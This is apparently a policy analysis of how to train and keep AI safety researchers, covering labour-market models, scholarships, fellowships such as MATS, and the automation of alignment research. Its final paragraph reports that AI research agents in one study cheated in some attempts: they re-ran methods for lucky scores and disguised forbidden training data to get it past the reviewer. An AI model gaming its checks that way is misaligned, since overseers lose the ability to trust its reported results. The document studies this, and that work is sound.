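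| Elasticity of supply | Researchers afterwards | Average pay afterwards | Share of the increase that goes into pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | £110,000 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1,032 | £106,600 | 67% |
| 1 | 1,049 | £104,900 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,074 | £102,400 | 25% |

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data and found that the supply of scientists responds little to pay. Because most research spending is salaries, a significant part of any new government money becomes higher wages. During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of the economy. By his estimates, which Romer reports, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50 per cent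 too high. Companies that received no government money also had to pay their scientists more, so public research partly displaced private research.

AI safety probably differs from physics in the 1980s in two ways. First, it is small compared with the fields whose researchers can move into it, such as mathematics, economics and cryptography. The Alignment Project already funds economists. The supply of researchers may therefore be fairly elastic even in the short run, though each economist who moves is one fewer for economics. Second, the employers bidding up pay in AI are mostly companies. When pay rises by 10 per cent, a testing institute with a fixed budget can afford 9 per cent fewer people, and one with fixed salaries loses staff to better offers.

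### Shortages, gluts and the cobweb

Because training takes time, a shortage can turn into a glut. In 1976 the economist Richard Freeman used data on American engineers to develop a cobweb model, named after the pattern it traces on a supply-and-demand graph. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* explains it with a sudden rise in demand for engineers, like the one that followed the creation of NASA in 1958. New engineers need about four years to train, so at first only pay can rise, and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay attracts students. When they graduate together, pay falls, people start to talk of a glut and enrolment drops. Four years later there are too few engineers again.

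Two equations are enough to reproduce this. Let *N*ₜ be the number of specialists in period *t* and *w*ₜ their pay in thousands of pounds. A period is the time it takes to train a specialist.

Demand: *N*ₜ = 2,160 − 10*w*ₜ

Supply: *N*ₜ = 8*w*ₜ₋₁

Employers respond to today's pay, while today's supply depends on the pay that students saw when they chose their course. The numbers are invented. Before the run, the constant in the demand equation is 1,800, and the market is in balance with 800 specialists earning £100,000. Demand then jumps to the level shown above, at which the market would balance with 960 specialists earning £120,000.

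| Period | Specialists, if students follow today's pay | Pay | Specialists, if students forecast correctly | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | £136,000 | 800 | £136,000 |
| 1 | 1,088 | £107,200 | 960 | £120,000 |
| 2 | 858 | £130,200 | 960 | £120,000 |
| 3 | 1,042 | £111,800 | 960 | £120,000 |
| 4 | 894 | £126,600 | 960 | £120,000 |

Each swing is four-fifths the size of the one before, because the 8 in the supply equation is four-fifths of the 10 in the demand equation. If students reacted more strongly to pay than employers did, the swings would grow. The swings in the model are exaggerated because the whole workforce chooses again every period. In a real profession, most people stay and only the number of newcomers fluctuates.

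A scholarship introduced at the wrong time makes the cycle worse. Ministers are most likely to fund places in period 0, when employers are complaining. If they train 100 extra people who graduate in period 1, there will be 1,188 specialists and pay will fall to £97,200. Because pay will be £10,000 lower than it would otherwise have been, the next group of students will be 80 smaller, which cancels most of the gain. A scholarship offered in period 1, when pay is low and fewer students are enrolling, would steady the market, but ministers would find the spending much harder to justify.

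Biomedical research in the United States had such a shock when Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. A biomedical doctorate often takes six years or more, so a student who enrolled in the last year of the expansion would have graduated around 2009, long after the growth had stopped.

### Whether students need the government's help to choose

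Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, doubted that engineers are short-sighted about their careers. They built a model in which students try to forecast demand over their careers, and it fitted the American data reasonably well. Enrolment was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. They concluded that subsidising technical training ahead of demand is a mistake unless policymakers know more about the future market than the people in it.

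The data don't firmly settle whether people forecast pay rationally or short-sightedly when they choose a profession. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* found that a cobweb model of one labour market, which assumes short-sighted forecasts, fitted the evidence almost as well as a model with rational forecasts, yet the two behaved very differently in simulations. A government could therefore justify either model with past data and reach quite different conclusions about a new scholarship depending on which it chose. Cycles in the number of people entering a profession don't prove short-sightedness either. *Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations* shows that these cycles can occur even when people forecast pay rationally and can change jobs freely.

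Ryoo and Rosen's result may also apply less well to doctorates. Participants in a workshop reported by the National Academies pointed out that the lags are much longer for doctorates and that people with different qualifications can often replace one another. In AI safety, for example, a good engineer without a doctorate can do a lot of the testing but perhaps less of the theory.

Romer agreed that subsidies should respect how the market works, but he thought universities were blocking that market by putting obstacles in the way of American students who wanted to become scientists. When his research assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for information, none supplied the distribution of their graduates' salaries, even after a second request. Seven of ten business schools included salary information in their first reply. Universities with fixed staff in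 other subjects also had reason to keep science courses small and hard. In a sample of selective universities, 54 per cent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or B, compared with 85 per cent in English. Among white students, 9 per cent planned to major in engineering when they arrived and 5 per cent graduated in it.

Students from abroad responded much more strongly. Between 1986 and 1995 the number of American science and engineering doctorates awarded to foreigners doubled, from 4,500 to 9,000 a year, while the number awarded to citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. Romer took this as a sign that the shortage of American science undergraduates was the bottleneck. Another reading is that Americans had better alternatives, such as jobs at New York banks, which they could take without needing a visa.

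He therefore proposed subsidising training instead of company research. Universities could compete for about $1 billion a year in grants to produce 100,000 more science and engineering degrees, or $10,000 per degree. The grants would pay directly for additional degrees, but universities might simply relabel existing ones, so he wanted national tests of what students had learned. He also proposed fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study in any science or engineering programme, offered to promising pupils before they started university. The government would choose the recipients at random from a pool such as the 100,000 pupils a year who passed an advanced calculus exam. Comparing them with the rest of the pool would show how many people the money had drawn into science.

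Romer's own evidence shows how subsidised training can go wrong. Federal research grants paid for a growing number of doctoral students to work as laboratory assistants, but universities did not create permanent jobs for them. In the life sciences, the share of people without a permanent full-time science job five or six years after their doctorate rose from 11 per cent in 1973 to 39 per cent in 1995. Romer proposed training students for work outside universities and giving the money to them, since they have more reason than professors to care about what happens after the doctorate.

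Romer argues that students lack information and university places, while Ryoo and Rosen argue that students find their way into the field without help. They can both be right if young people respond well to opportunities but universities are slow to admit them. In that case, a government should pay for places before it pays for scholarships, and the conversion courses offer modest support for that approach.

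Another argument for subsidy holds even if the government can't forecast the job market better than anyone else. If safety research protects people who never pay for it, employers will offer too few jobs in it, and even students who forecast the job market perfectly will choose other fields. But training is an odd place to start fixing this, because a graduate who can test models can usually also build them, and will do so if that is where the jobs are. Paying for research posts would address the shortage of jobs directly and give students a reason to train. The government does know more than others about its own future hiring, but the cancelled CyberCorps offers suggest that it can't always predict even that.

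### What larger and more numerous fellowships do

The longest record of how students respond to fellowships comes from the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program, which has supported American graduate students since 1952 without a service obligation. In *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering* (2005), Richard Freeman, Tanwin Chang and Hanley Chiang studied more than 200,000 applications submitted up to 2004. The number of awards rose and fell without a clear trend while the number of science graduates grew, so by the 2000s there were about a third as many awards per new science and engineering graduate as between the 1950s and the 1970s.

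More people applied when the stipend was worth more relative to what graduates could earn at work. The economists argued that larger and more numerous awards would draw more outstanding students into science. The rise in applications is good evidence that money changes behaviour, but it doesn't show how many more people became scientists. Some of the additional applicants were surely going to do a doctorate anyway and applied because the award was larger.

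Most winners would probably have done a doctorate without the award. NSF says the programme receives nearly 14,000 applications a year and makes about 2,000 awards, and most people near the top of such a list could get a funded place without it. The fellowship may still matter because winners no longer depend on a professor's grant and can choose their own topic. In a young field like AI safety, few senior professors have grants to offer, so that freedom could be worth more than a small increase in the number of doctorates.

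### Scholarships for AI without a service obligation

Britain's newest scheme, the Spärck AI Scholarships, resembles the American fellowship more than the conversion awards. Named after the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, it pays for full-time master's degrees at nine universities. DSIT provided £17.2 million, according to O'Shea's *Imperial selected to deliver new government-backed Spärck AI Scholarships*. FindAMasters' *Spärck AI Scholarship* lists up to 100 places for 2026–27, open to home and overseas students. If fees and living costs come to £60,000 per place (an invented but plausible figure), the money would cover about 290 places, so it presumably has to last several years.

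Companies offer scholars mentoring and contacts, and scholars can apply for a work placement near the end of the course. Imperial College London's *Spärck AI Scholarships* lists seven companies, including Darktrace, which sells cybersecurity, and Faculty, the firm that lent an employee to DSIT. None of them is a leading model developer. The first scholars started in October 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

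The rules suggest that most scholarships will go to people who would have trained anyway. The University of Bristol's *Spärck AI scholarship* was open only to people who had already applied for one of the eligible degrees, and selection is by merit, which favours those with the best alternatives. Imperial promised a decision by 31 July for courses starting in October, which is late for anyone who couldn't afford the degree without the award. However, a full scholarship is worth several times the £10,000 conversion award, so it should be more likely to affect whether someone takes the degree.

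Scholarship students are not guaranteed any teaching on safety. Bristol's advertisement mentions "responsible" AI development, but the eligible degrees at the University of Edinburgh are in artificial intelligence, data science, cognitive science, signal processing and AI for business. A student on one of these degrees could write a dissertation on model safeguards or spend the year learning to forecast sales. The conversion courses were just as broad, and aimed to increase the number and diversity of AI and data specialists.

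Doctoral training centres can make safety much more central to the programme. They recruit students in yearly groups and teach them together, usually over four years. In 2019 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, put £100 million into sixteen AI centres for about 1,000 students, and partners including companies pledged another £78 million in cash and in kind. UKRI announced £117 million for twelve more AI centres in 2023. One of the original sixteen, run by King's College London and Imperial, is devoted to safe and trusted AI. Its students mainly work on systems that reason with explicit models and rules, whose behaviour is easier to check than a chatbot's. This is safety research, but a graduate might need to learn a good deal more before testing a language model for AISI.

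The Australian version gives companies a larger role. CSIRO, the national science agency, runs the Next Generation Graduates Program. The 2021 federal budget set aside about A$47 million for it over six years, divided between AI and other emerging technologies. Students join a group that works on a shared theme with industry partners, who help pay for the scholarships and take students on placement. Whether a student learns anything about AI safety depends on the group's theme.

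| Scheme | Public money | Places | What companies contribute | Safety in the teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion courses, first phase | £13.5 million | 952 scholarships, 7,604 students | Placements and projects | Not a programme aim |
| Conversion courses, second phase | About £10,000 per scholarship | 1,578 scholarships | 12 scholarships and £5.49 million of other support | Not a programme aim |
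| Spärck scholarships | £17.2 million | Up to 100 in the first year | Mentoring, optional placements | Depends on the degree |
| UK doctoral centres, 2019 round | £100 million | About 1,000 | Part of £78 million from partners | Central at one centre |
| Australian graduates programme | About A$47 million | Several hundred | Part of the scholarship, placements | Depends on the group |

The doctoral centres cost about £100,000 of public money per student, ten times as much as a conversion scholarship. They may still be better value if the aim is more people who can do original safety research, because a conversion course initially gets a former biologist a first job in data science and seldom much more. The centres also have a clear advantage on additionality, because very few people can pay for a doctorate themselves. A funded place therefore usually creates a doctoral student, although perhaps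 one who would otherwise have taken a place in another subject.

### Visas and stipends

A visa can bring in a fully trained person within months. According to the National Academies, skilled-worker visas allow the number of engineers to change in about a year instead of four, and they make swings in pay smaller. A visa increases the supply of experts in the country that issues it, but, as with a secondment, the total number worldwide stays the same.

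Visas also determine how much a country gains from its own universities. When universities add places and overseas students fill them, as they did on the conversion courses, the new graduates increase the local workforce only if they can stay.

Recent American policy has made hiring from abroad more expensive. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers, for an initial twelve months, to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, when the worker is outside the country. The fee equals almost three years of the $37,000 stipend that the National Science Foundation pays its fellows. A company that offers researchers millions can easily afford it, but it would be a heavy expense for a university or small safety charity. Foreign students already in the United States could generally change to an H-1B without the payment, so the order did more to stop new arrivals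 than to push out recent graduates. A separate rule, in force since February 2026, gives better-paid applicants a higher chance in the annual visa lottery, which many charities and start-ups have to use but universities do not.

In June 2025 Britain announced a £54 million fund to bring 60 to 80 leading researchers and their teams to the country, or between £675,000 and £900,000 for each leading researcher. That would pay for seven to nine doctoral students at the cost of the 2019 centres, but the researchers can start at once and can supervise students, and new fields often lack supervisors. But the government also decided to shorten the visa that lets overseas graduates stay and look for work. People who apply from January 2027 with a bachelor's or master's degree will get eighteen months instead of two years, while those with doctorates keep three years. An overseas Spärck scholar who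 started in October 2026 will finish in autumn 2027 and could stay on this visa until about spring 2029. That is roughly two and a half years in Britain, half of the five years' residence that AISI normally expects for security clearance.

Stipends work more slowly than visas, and funders with a fixed budget must choose between supporting more students and paying each one more. UKRI raised its minimum doctoral stipend by 8 per cent for 2025–26, from £19,237 to £20,780. A budget that supported 1,000 students at the old rate would support 926 at the new one, so fewer would finish unless the rise kept enough students from dropping out. The rise could also improve the quality of applicants, as Freeman and his colleagues argued, but the new stipend is still less than a third of the £65,000 at which AISI's advertised salaries start.

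In the United States, the number of fellowships has changed more than their value. According to College Help Guide, an advice site, the National Science Foundation first made about 1,000 awards in 2025 and later added 500, then made 2,500 in 2026. If 14,000 people applied each year, their chances rose from about 11 to 18 per cent. Students and the laboratories that hope to recruit them can't plan around odds that change this much. Many of the 2026 fellows will finish their doctorates around 2031 or later, and there may not be a shortage by then.

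## Where trained people go to work

Most people who finish a doctorate in AI join a company, and very few enter government. Of those who graduated in the United States and Canada in 2024, 62.8 per cent went into industry, 31.6 per cent stayed in universities and 2.0 per cent entered government, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. That 2.0 per cent was nine people, fewer than the fifteen highly paid temporary appointments AISI made in six months of 2025.

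The underlying data come from the Computing Research Association's annual survey of university departments. The association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* has newer results, but they cover all American doctorates in computing, not only those in AI.

| First job | New AI doctorates, US and Canada, 2024 | New computing doctorates, US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 288 (62.8%) | 935 (61.7%) |
| Universities | 145 (31.6%) | 488 (32.2%) |
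| Government | 9 (2.0%) | 44 (2.9%) |
| Self-employed, unemployed or other | 17 (3.7%) | 48 (3.2%) |

The percentages for 2025 leave out 578 graduates, more than a quarter of the total, whose jobs CRA could not establish.

Stanford HAI uses its figures to dispute the idea of a brain drain from universities. The number of new AI doctorates rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and nearly all of the increase went into academic jobs. That shift may already be over. Among departments that reported every year, industry's share of new computing doctorates fell from 63.1 per cent in 2022 to 54.8 per cent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 per cent in 2025.

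Citizenship rules also reduce the share of graduates who work in government. Students from abroad earned 55 per cent of American doctorates in AI software fields in 2024, and most federal jobs are open only to citizens.

### How companies draw researchers out of universities

A first academic job is often a temporary research post, so counting first jobs understates how many people companies eventually hire. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked published papers to American employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and charities, but the growth in young researchers leaving academia came from moves to large, long-established firms.

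Among researchers under 40, the share leaving universities each year rose from about 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021. Over five years, a university would lose 20 per cent of a group of young researchers at the 2010 rate and 29 per cent at the 2021 rate. About 70 per cent of those who leave do not return within five years. Their earnings rise by 63 per cent relative to those of similar researchers who move between universities. The best-paid 1 per cent in industry earned about $1.9 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for their academic equivalents (both in 2015 dollars). The data stop before ChatGPT's release, and the gap has probably widened since.

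Success in research makes people more likely to leave for industry. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. This is better evidence than a count of departures, because the two groups differed mainly in the conference's decision. The finding is awkward for a government that pays for doctorates, since a scholarship that helps a student publish also makes that student more visible to companies.

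*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found the same pattern in publication data, with young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions the most likely to leave. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a version of this result in which researchers about five years into their careers with some of the most cited work were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two extremes, so we can learn little from it about the typical researcher, but the young, highly cited group includes people who would otherwise have become the next generation of supervisors.

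Press reports from 2026 suggest that departures from universities are speeding up. *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that more than 80 current and former professors are at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and that universities cancelled some courses because nobody was left to teach them. Many professors are formally on leave, but Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, according to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

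When departments lose professors, they have fewer places for students. In the departments that CRA follows from year to year, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6 per cent and the number of full professors by 5.4 per cent. Ninety per cent of all responding departments lost at least one member of staff in 2025, though departments expect to hire about 11.5 per cent more assistant professors next year. New enrolments on computer science doctorates fell by 15 per cent in 2025, so fewer people will graduate in the early 2030s.

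A researcher who joins a company may still work on safety. In July 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the most prestigious prize in his field and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). He may well do more for safety there than he would have in Toronto, but the public has less access to work done inside companies. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who left for industry published about 65 per cent fewer papers a year and were granted several times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms result in about 1,000 fewer public AI papers a year.

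### Why the same training serves both kinds of work

Machine learning students learn to prepare data, train a model, measure the result and work out why it fell short. These steps are the same whether the aim is a model that writes better code or a less deceptive one. The techniques overlap too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to make small models behave better. Of the methods the agents tried against power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Developers use the same technique to make chatbots more helpful, changing only which answer counts as better.

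Safety research can also unintentionally make models more capable. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the method helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Similarly, a government can use a test of hacking ability to judge how dangerous a model is, and the developer can use the same results to decide what to improve.

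Specialised training helps only a little to keep people in safety work. In 2024 MATS, a fellowship that trains people for AI safety, listed three former scholars under work on AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general ability. These cases are few, but they show how easily someone can move from safety to capabilities inside a company that does both. A person hired for a safety team can change teams without changing employer, and the move would go undetected under any scholarship contract.

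Some knowledge is harder to transfer, and most degrees teach little of it. This includes how to control an untrustworthy model or judge whether a chatbot's answer would really help someone make a pathogen.

### Short safety fellowships

Fellowships such as MATS take people who already have technical skills and try to move them into safety research within a few months. The summer 2026 fellowship lasted 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely. MATS gave each fellow $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals, travel and a research manager. MATS, which now runs three cohorts a year, says it offered $5,000 a month for the autumn cohort and raised the computing budget to $8,000 a month.

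The stipend and computing for one summer fellow came to $27,000, less than a quarter of the $120,000 a two-year CyberCorps award might cost, but the full cost of a fellow is higher. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement, states that the organisation directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards safety research. If that meant $20 million a year, all spent on three cohorts of 120 fellows, each fellow would cost about $56,000.

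However, the two prices cover different things, because a degree teaches the basics and a fellowship relies on someone else having paid for that teaching. According to MATS, 48 per cent of scholars in its winter 2023–24 cohort were still studying for a degree and 10 per cent already had a doctorate.

According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, around 600 reached the final stage and about 120 received offers, or one in eighteen applicants. A language model did the first screening. Many mentors also tested finalists' "research taste", the ability to tell a promising idea from a poor one, by asking them to assess an imaginary research project. 394 finalists took this test, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*

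By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows. It reports that about 80 per cent of alumni work in AI safety or security and that about 10 per cent have co-founded companies or research groups in the field. It also reports that more than 200 work at organisations that include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI and the think tank RAND. MATS doesn't break that number down, so it's unclear how many add to public-sector safety work by joining bodies such as AISI rather than companies such as OpenAI.

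The best detail comes from a survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025, though MATS openly acknowledges its weaknesses. Only 123 people answered, a little over a quarter of all alumni, and successful alumni were probably more likely to reply. The results are also hard to reconcile. The table by cohort puts 83 to 100 per cent of respondents at AI safety organisations, while the written summary puts 50 to over 80 per cent at safety non-profits or companies. For the latest cohort, the table lists 94 per cent at safety organisations and 100 per cent at leading AI companies, so it must count most people in both groups.

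Even a perfect survey could not show what alumni would have done without the programme. MATS has asked scholars to guess, and their answers included independent research. Some of the people who beat seventeen other applicants to a place were presumably keen and able enough to get into safety research anyway. Some of the programme's benefits to alumni may also not have benefited the field. When alumni described how it helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but if the number of jobs is fixed, a stronger CV mostly helps one candidate beat another.

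Tracing rejected applicants would reveal more, as it would for the conversion scholarships. MATS's mentors rank their applicants, so those just below the line for an offer should closely resemble those just above it, as with the accepted and rejected authors in the conference study. If 80 per cent of those just above the line were working in safety two years later, compared with 60 per cent of those just below it, one in five of that first group would be working in safety because of the fellowship. MATS admits that its view of its impact is "still more qualitative than it should be", and is hiring an analyst to estimate what an additional fellow is worth.

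Anthropic runs its own fellowship and invited applications for 2026 on its *Alignment Science Blog*. It does not appear to have published how many people apply or are accepted. The fellowship's great advantage is access to models that no university could offer. Chen Yueh-Han, lead author of the study of AI agents, was a fellow, and the team tested its methods on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. But the fellowship also introduces good young researchers to one employer months before a public institute could get them through security clearance.

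AISI doesn't seem to run a comparable fellowship, although some of its staff mentor MATS fellows, which lets them meet future recruits with little effort. The Astra Fellowship, run by the American non-profit Constellation, aims more directly at hiring. Peter Wallich, the former AISI adviser who manages the fellowship's relaunch, told GovInsider that it makes specialist safety staff easier to find and less risky to employ.

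### Too few people or too few places

MATS describes AI safety as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems. On this view, employers have important work and the money to fund it but can't find enough capable people. The opposing view is that plenty of capable people want to do safety research, but jobs, supervisors and funding are short. The disagreement matters for public spending because more scholarships would help in the first case, but in the second they would mostly add to the number of people waiting for jobs.

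| What to measure | If trained people are short | If jobs, supervisors or money are short |
|---|---|---|
| How long funded vacancies stay open | Many months | A few weeks |
| Rejected finalists | Employers would not hire them with a bigger budget | Employers would hire many of them |
| Trained people a year later | Nearly all in safety jobs | Many in other work or living on short grants |
| Effect of a new research group | It takes staff from existing groups | It recruits newcomers easily |

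Pay is a poor guide here, because companies bid it up whether or not safety researchers are short.

There is no official count of AI safety researchers or vacancies, and nobody seems to publish how long vacancies last. The available numbers are only weak evidence. One MATS cohort is about as large as AISI's whole technical workforce, and MATS plans to run three a year. Even if every fellow wanted to work for government, AISI and CAISI could not hire them all.

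The number of applicants also suggests a shortage of places. MATS turned away about 2,080 people in one round, and the Alignment Project also rejected most of its applicants. But many of those applicants may not have been good enough, so the rejections could reflect a high standard rather than a small budget. Better evidence comes from people who had already been selected and trained. According to MATS, 61 per cent of the scholars from one extended programme were working full-time on AI safety in December 2024, some months after it ended, but only 6 per cent had jobs at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research and 17 per cent had found no work. The field has since grown, so the situation may have improved.

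Both sides are probably right about different people. There seem to be more beginners than jobs for them, but too few people who can lead a research project. Beginners also need supervisors, and MATS needs about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Most of those mentors trained years ago, in universities or companies that are now short of supervisors themselves. Too little training in the past can therefore limit the number of places today, and funding another hundred students won't produce more supervisors for several years. Paying experienced researchers to supervise would help sooner, but companies outbid the government for them.

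### From 100 scholarships to years of public safety work

The effect of a scholarship programme on public safety work is the product of four numbers:

*P* = *G* × *s* × *g* × *y*

*P* is person-years of public-sector AI safety work, *G* is the number of additional graduates, *s* is the share of them who enter safety work, *g* is the share of those entrants who work in government, and *y* is the number of years they stay.

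Judging by the English conversion courses, 100 scholarships produce about 30 additional graduates. Nobody has measured *s* for a broad AI degree, so 10 per cent is a guess, and perhaps too high. The nearest available figure for *g* is the 2 per cent of North American AI doctoral graduates who enter government, although it covers a different country and a higher degree. Two years is the length of an AISI temporary appointment. The result is 30 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.12 person-years, or about six weeks of one person's work.

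Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, but some have much more room to rise than others. The table below shows the result of raising each in turn to roughly the highest value that seems possible.

| Scenario | *G* | *s* | *g* | *y* | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 10% | 2% | 2 | 0.12 |
| Every graduate is additional | 90 | 10% | 2% | 2 | 0.36 |
| People stay ten years | 30 | 10% | 2% | 10 | 0.6 |
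| As many enter safety as MATS reports | 30 | 80% | 2% | 2 | 0.96 |
| As many enter government as from CyberCorps | 30 | 10% | 88% | 2 | 5.3 |
| MATS's and CyberCorps's shares together | 30 | 80% | 88% | 2 | 42 |

The share of trained people who enter government matters most, because it is close to zero and so has the most room to grow. Giving every scholarship to someone who would not otherwise have trained, as most advice on scholarships aims to do, would only triple the result.

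The true value of *g* is probably higher than 2 per cent for people already in safety work, since public testing institutes are among the field's larger employers. At 10 per cent, 100 scholarships would yield 0.6 person-years. That is still poor value if public safety work is the only aim, because at £10,000 each the scholarships cost £1 million, enough to pay for an experienced AISI engineer for about five years. But most scholarships have other purposes, and the formula leaves out safety work in companies, charities and universities. With that work included, the starting point yields six person-years.

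The result in the last row of the table depends on public institutes hiring 21 newcomers at once. AISI seems to need about 30 replacements a year, but many of those posts are for engineers and team leaders, not new master's graduates. If AISI had room for five newcomers, the result would be 10 person-years, not 42. If five equally good people would have taken those jobs without the scholarships, the scholarships would add nothing. A government that wants more safety staff should therefore create the junior posts first and then decide how many scholarships it needs to fill them.

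### When AI does the research

All these estimates assume that people do the research. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner published evidence that AI can already do part of it better and more cheaply.

They chose ten common faults in language models, including deception, flattering the user and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results and improve on them.

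The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

If a model resisted 60 per cent of jailbreaks before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method scored 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of several such scores. This mean is zero if any score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring the others. The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

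For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the faults. The researchers averaged two and a half years in the field, and each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average. Excluding the computing used for training, five agents at $4 an hour each cost about $128 over that time, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's idea. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

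The contest was uneven because the researchers submitted one proposal and could not revise it, while the agents learned from failure and the winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A researcher with the same number of tries might have done much better, but would have needed months, and that time is what matters most in this kind of work.

The agents' work could be scored, a large advantage that much safety research lacks. When researchers try to predict the risks of future models, or to tell whether a model is hiding something, no test gives them the right answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing work on such questions with mistakes that neither they nor the people checking the work notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that wasn't safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

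*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one skill of this harder kind. Experienced safety researchers rated research proposals written by an AI model, and the study kept 92 pairs in which they considered one proposal clearly better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and other human researchers would agree on an estimated 77 per cent. Two other leading models did little better than guessing.

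This is weaker evidence of a lasting human advantage than it looks. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The researchers' own agreement was only 53 per cent before they discussed the proposals and 68 per cent afterwards, counting only strongly held opinions, and it reached 77 per cent once the team also dropped the close calls. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap.

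*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study, supports the same conclusion about judgement. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked problems similar to the researchers' but rarely the same concrete approaches. Similarity to human work is a questionable measure of quality, since a better idea might look quite different, but experts who reviewed proposals blind also gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared.

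Agents can already fine-tune a model against a standard test for a few dollars an hour, so that skill will probably be worth little by the time someone starting a four-year doctorate now finishes it. The ability to choose what to test should stay valuable for longer. Chen and colleagues still needed people to pick the ten faults and check that the tests measured them, and their agents could not have worked on a new fault without a test for it. A doctorate that spends its first two years on routine experiments is therefore a riskier investment than one that soon has students designing tests, looking for faults nobody has described and finding errors in an agent's work.

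It would be rash to stop funding doctorates, though, because nobody knows whether models will match experienced researchers' judgement in 2028 or much later, and a country that stops training people can't quickly start again. Shorter programmes can serve as a hedge, since they can adapt faster. MATS could change what it teaches twelve times during one doctorate. Universities could also let students leave after a year or two with a useful qualification if the field changes.

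Automation may reduce the number of junior jobs before it reduces the need for senior researchers. Most researchers learn to judge which ideas will work by running other people's experiments. If supervisors give those experiments to AI agents, they will have more time, but the next supervisors will have had less practice. Public institutes might have to pay juniors to do work that an agent could do faster, so that the juniors learn.

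Agents also create work for people who can check them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was re-running an unchanged method to get a lucky score, but some agents disguised forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. The team relied on other AI models to catch the cheating. One person would have needed about 40 working weeks to check all 1,601 methods at one hour each.
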